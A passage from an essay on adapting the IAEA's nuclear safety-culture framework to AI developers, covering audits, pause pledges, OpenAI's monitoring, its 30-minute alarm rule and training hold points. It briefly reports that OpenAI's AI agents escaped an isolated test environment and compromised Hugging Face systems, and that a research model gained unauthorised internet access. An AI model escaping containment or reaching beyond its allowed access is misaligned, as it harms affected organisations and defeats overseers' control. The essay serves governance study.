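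The IAEA could be discreet because a SCART report went to the plant and to the national regulator, which had power over the operating licence. A confidential report on an AI company might reach nobody with comparable power. Published grades can put pressure on companies by themselves. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

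The IAEA, by contrast, refuses to rank plants or publish ratings. A culture assessment depends on what people are willing to say, and a required score would give both staff and managers a reason to say less. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Boeing, where some employees were assigned to represent the interests of the American aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39 percent of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Employees with such fears would have had even more reason to be cautious in an interview that could decide whether Boeing was allowed to sell its aircraft.

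The same problem may be worse at AI developers. Brundage and colleagues, discussing who could serve as an auditor, note that many experts in the field hold equity in AI companies. An employee with shares would know that a frank answer might delay a release and reduce the value of those shares. Managers would be tempted to steer the assessors towards the most contented departments.

Another question is where to set the cut-off. When Morrow and colleagues wrote, nobody had settled this even for nuclear plants, where researchers have far more data. Near any cut-off, one reviewer's change of mind could decide whether a company was free to release its model.

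These objections are strongest against scores based on interviews and surveys. They have less force against grades like those of SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, which rely on public documents and past incidents rather than candid answers, and against requirements that auditors can check in a company's records. For example, Brundage and colleagues imagine an audit at their second level finding that a company followed its "release gate", the set of conditions a model must meet before deployment. A regulator could reasonably require that finding, and could also require the company to answer every safety concern in writing by a fixed date.

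A more workable requirement would be for developers to undergo an assessment of their culture that they could pass or fail only on matters of record. The assessors would keep individual answers and ratings confidential, but the company would have to publish the main recommendations and, a year later, what it had done about them. The public would learn less than from a score. Companies could also game the records, for instance by answering every concern on time and changing nothing. Brundage and colleagues accept that a second-level audit would miss a long-running effort at concealment, but an engineer who knew about the concealment would have less to lose by telling the assessors.

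## How far the five characteristics fit an AI lab

The public record from 2026 contains some information on each of the five characteristics. Much of it concerns OpenAI, which published a good deal about its safeguards after its AI agents got out of an isolated test environment in July and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Companies disclose different things, so the record can't be used to compare them.

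### The characteristics one by one

Safety is a recognized value in an AI company if managers will give something up for it, such as a release date or a lead over a rival. A promise to stop work when a model becomes too dangerous is about the strongest commitment of this kind a company can make. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once contained a firmer promise to pause than it does now. The Future of Life Institute calls version 3.0 a "walk-back" and wants Anthropic to reverse it. The institute also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies make a pause depend on what competitors do.

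One reading is that safety now ranks below keeping up with competitors. A defender could answer that when a careful developer pauses, a less careful one takes the lead. Nuclear operators don't face this problem, because shutting down one reactor doesn't make the next one more dangerous. The policy's text doesn't show which reasoning prevailed. The IAEA expects managers to explain decisions like this one, so an assessor would ask Anthropic's engineers what explanation they got and whether they believed it.

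A lab's budget is better evidence of its commitment to safety than its pledges are. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run. That is a real cost, although the figure isn't a share of the company's whole budget.

Leadership for safety is easiest to see when a chief executive talks about slowing down. In September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that Sam Altman had talked with OpenAI staff about a voluntary pause, possibly coordinated with rivals. The Future of Life Institute had already noted in July that such offers come with heavy conditions. Companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that others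 could verify, and nobody has defined what would start or end a pause.

The IAEA judges leaders by what they do as well as what they say, and OpenAI did more than it had said it would. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company slowed down in August without waiting for anyone else. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But the slowdown followed a serious incident, so it is weak evidence of what Altman would do without such an incident and with a rival about to overtake OpenAI.

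Most staff see their team leader far more often than the chief executive, so the team leader's example may matter more. An assessor could sit in on a meeting where a safety check threatens a deadline. The assessor could also ask staff for cases where their input led to a change, which the IAEA thinks individuals should be able to cite. Axios reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. That is evidence of concern, but it doesn't measure culture, because worried staff may work at a company where people speak freely, or at one where they talk to reporters because managers won't listen.

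The simplest question about accountability is who can stop a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group. The board committee has at least used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said it twice formally requested a delay, in trial testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

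OpenAI has since added a rule for emergencies. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This partly follows the IAEA's advice to settle who is accountable for an operational decision before anyone carries it out. But three teams share the duty, and an assessor would have to watch a drill or a real alert to learn whether someone makes the decision or each team waits for the others.

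Safety is part of every activity at an AI company only if it covers research as well as products, since a model can do harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, and OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. The review also bears on accountability, because someone has to approve the model at a set point. In July the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff got broad access, instead of afterwards.

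This characteristic also covers working conditions, about which the companies publish very little. The IAEA's advice on night work and overtime is relevant because OpenAI's alerts can presumably arrive at any hour, and an engineer woken at three in the morning would have half an hour to judge a complicated log. Assessors would need to see the rota and overtime records and spend a few nights with the people on call.

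Learning is the most documented of the five characteristics. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to build new tests. After the Hugging Face incident, it isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which until then had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. In September its monitors caught a research model that had gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The IAEA looks for a low rate of repeat events, and the September incident was in some respects a repeat, but the monitors worked and managers acted on what they found.

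OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the company's investigations show a need for stronger standards across the industry. The IAEA lists unwillingness to share experience as a symptom of declining safety culture, so publishing is some evidence of a healthy one, though a company under scrutiny also has an interest in presenting its own failure as an industry-wide problem.

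METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published an investigation of the incident in August. Its title suggests that it covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Investigators of safety culture would ask about the people: whether anyone had noticed the gaps in monitoring before July, whom they told, and what happened next. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident, where "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge coexisted with formal compliance. Interviews are a better way to find such overlooking than a technical report.

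### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences they stress include these: AI is software and hard to monitor, it develops very fast, private companies dominate it whereas governments controlled early nuclear work, and the world has no shared view of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many of these differences are stronger objections to an international inspectorate for AI than to a list of questions about how a company treats its engineers.

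Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the match is not close, because it supplies concepts, shows which policies failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The works on domestic regulation, including those on safety culture, are fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear practice, though they offer proposals rather than results. Kierans and colleagues limit the comparison to civil nuclear power, where the danger is an accident, and exclude weapons. This removes several of the objections in Hatz's review, but some of the framework's assumptions are also a problem inside a company.

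### No licence and no nuclear regulator

The 2006 framework assumes that a company holds an operating licence and that an independent regulator has power over it. American AI companies need no such licence to train a model, though governments can still intervene. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release. But the department used an export-control directive and cited national security, which differs greatly from the steady, constructive relationship with a regulator that the IAEA has in mind.

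Governments are introducing safety laws, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices match California's and the EU's requirements. Meanwhile, courts, insurers and credit rating agencies can do some of a regulator's work. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even where a whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, although doing so was common practice. By the same logic, a voluntary safety standard can acquire legal force. Kierans and colleagues also cite research showing that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on their governance as a whole, not just on whether they meet minimum requirements.

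OpenAI has also begun to let assessors in. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and includes protocols for discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and disputes. Their task is to evaluate the models' alignment, the safeguards and the monitoring, so they may learn about culture only in passing, and none can take away a licence. These substitutes for a regulator do fairly little for accountability to the public. Accountability inside the company doesn't require a regulator, since a board can decide who may stop a training run.

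### Unknown hazards and unsettled procedures

Reactor operators know their main hazard, a release of radioactive material, and have decades of procedures for preventing it, so a high level of compliance is some evidence of safety. At an AI company, the procedures may be out of date by the time staff have learned them. OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, describes safety cases as an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

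The IAEA's 2009 guide covers this kind of work in an appendix on research and development for nuclear installations. Under the appendix, research may start from a hypothesis and have many possible solutions. The lead researcher writes a plan that states the possible results (including calculated predictions), their expected effects on safety, and the criteria for success or failure. The plan includes hold points, where managers or peers review those criteria. Researchers record and analyse any departure from what they expected. The people who assess the work must be clearly independent of those who do it, and nobody should apply the results until the organization has validated them and assessed their implications for safety.

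A training run would fit this scheme quite well. Before the run, the team would write down which abilities it expected the model to have and which results would make the team stop. At each hold point, someone outside the team would compare the model's abilities with those predictions. An unexpected skill would be a deviation to investigate, even if the model had passed every test. OpenAI is moving in this direction, since it now believes companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

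The IAEA's graded approach also helps. Organizations apply requirements most strictly where the hazards and possible consequences are greatest, and for research they can also consider whether the concept is new and whether anyone can repeat the results. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, has similarly said that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk", eWeek reports. The approach's weakness is that somebody has to grade the work first. Before July, OpenAI in effect graded its monitoring by concentrating on the activities it considered riskiest, and it later decided to cover more. When a hazard is unfamiliar, it is safer to give new work a high grade until evidence justifies a lower one.

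Settled procedures did not always protect nuclear plants either. Chernobyl's operators insisted to investigators that they had followed theirs faithfully, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters.

### Slow culture, fast models

METR reported in November that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The IAEA says a profound change of culture might take several years. If METR's trend held for three years, time horizons would grow roughly a thousandfold. They would grow 32-fold even in the 18 months that could pass between a SCART mission and its follow-up, so the returning assessors might find staff with the same attitudes in charge of far more capable systems.

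Slow cultural change matters less if procedures can change faster than attitudes. OpenAI rewrote its monitoring rules within weeks of the July incident. A habit such as stopping when in doubt doesn't need to be rewritten for each new model, so it helps that habits are slow to change. The IAEA describes the goal as an organization that can diagnose its own problems and transform itself as its environment changes. AI companies need that ability too, but the description is little help to a company that hasn't yet formed the habit of stopping when in doubt.

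Speed also strains safety culture. Kroll and colleagues describe "permanent rush cultures", in which organizations make up for delays by cutting safety margins. At Chernobyl, a safety test was delayed for many hours, into the night, so that the plant could keep supplying factories that had quotas to meet, and the late shift did not recognize the hazard the delay created. Kroll and colleagues see the same pressure in the AI race and its rapid product cycles. Since the IAEA advises each industry to adapt the harmonized model, a version for AI companies should restore the old attribute on time pressure, workload and stress.

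### When software does the work

Nearly all the attributes describe people, who can question an instruction, trust a manager or fear for their jobs. Yet Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026. A few of the attributes would also make sense for AI models. For example, OpenAI is training its models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, which resembles the open reporting of errors. But a company checks such behaviour with technical tests, and a model's next version may behave differently.

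AI agents fit better into the IAEA guide's account of safety as the result of interaction between individuals, technology and the organization. Agents belong with the technology, so the assessor examines how people work with them. One of the agency's techniques for preventing errors is the peer check, where a second person examines an action before the first carries it out. When a model writes the code, checking becomes a larger part of an engineer's job, so a questioning attitude matters more.

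It is less certain whether engineers can do this well. Kroll and colleagues argue that humans generally make poor backups for automation, because people who aren't in active control become complacent and lose track of the situation. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a whole system fails, such as the safety driver whom prosecutors charged after a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018. A rule that an engineer must approve every piece of AI-written code would look like clear accountability on paper, but an assessor would have to observe how much code arrives, how long each check takes and how often anyone rejects a change.

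### Culture as something to install

Kroll and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply at a nuclear plant. Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn against treating culture as an operating system that engineers can install. They argue that culture grows out of an organization's history and distribution of power. It affects which safety actions people consider possible and legitimate, but it doesn't ensure that people take them. For example, a culture may permit a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the organization has decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

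A list of characteristics makes it easy to mistake formal measures for a safety culture. A company can appoint a devil's advocate to show that it welcomes dissent, but Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which this had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or the others saw it as a formality. Having a risk department isn't enough either. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk staff's own stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would threaten the bank's bonds. The staff responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

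The IAEA partly agrees with this objection, since its guide says that changing the culture should not be an end in itself. But the guide also lists activities that could demonstrate nearly every attribute, and a company could carry out most of them for show. The characteristics can still be used to find out what a company is like. The objection counts against adopting them as a programme and expecting that to make models safer.

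It also suggests that assessors should look for concerns that a company has agreed in advance to treat as decisive. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is such an agreement, because an unresolved alarm should stop the work without further argument. An engineer who has doubts but no alarm to point to is in a weaker position. Even if the Safety Advisory Group takes up the concern, the leadership can reject its advice.
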